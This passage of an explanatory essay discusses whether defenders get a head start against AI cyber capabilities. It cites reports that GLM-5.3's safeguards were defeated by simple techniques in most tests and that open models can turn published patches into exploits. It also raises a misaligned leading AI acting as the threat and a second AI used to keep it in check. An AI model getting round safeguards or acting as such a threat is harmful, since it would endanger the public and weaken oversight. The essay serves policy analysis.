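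The idea of giving defenders a head start was first tested in 2026, when Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities with weak safeguards, which simple techniques defeated 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's scores also put the model close to Mythos Preview.

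Nobody had observed a wave of attacks by late September. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) then describes a surge of critical flaws that people called "Black October", along with more reported hacks and overstretched emergency responders. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. He largely stands by this, though he is nervous about it. Public infrastructure had not collapsed, and some of the surge came from defenders finding and repairing flaws. A few weeks is too short to tell how much harm will follow.

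*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. So even after a successful head start, defenders have to keep delivering repairs quickly.

Defenders may have no head start against a misaligned AI, because the most advanced AI could itself be the threat. Its developer may also use it internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* noted that government testers examined models only before their external release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. Earlier disclosure to governments would give defenders more time.

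Whether people should want AI to spread slowly also depends on the threat. Slow spread protects them from small groups, because fewer attackers have the best tools. But Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so faster spread could help people resist a dominant AI or a state that controlled one. If others take six months to catch up with the leading AI, that may be too little time for a hospital to replace its old software, but too long a wait for anyone relying on a second AI to keep the leading one in check.
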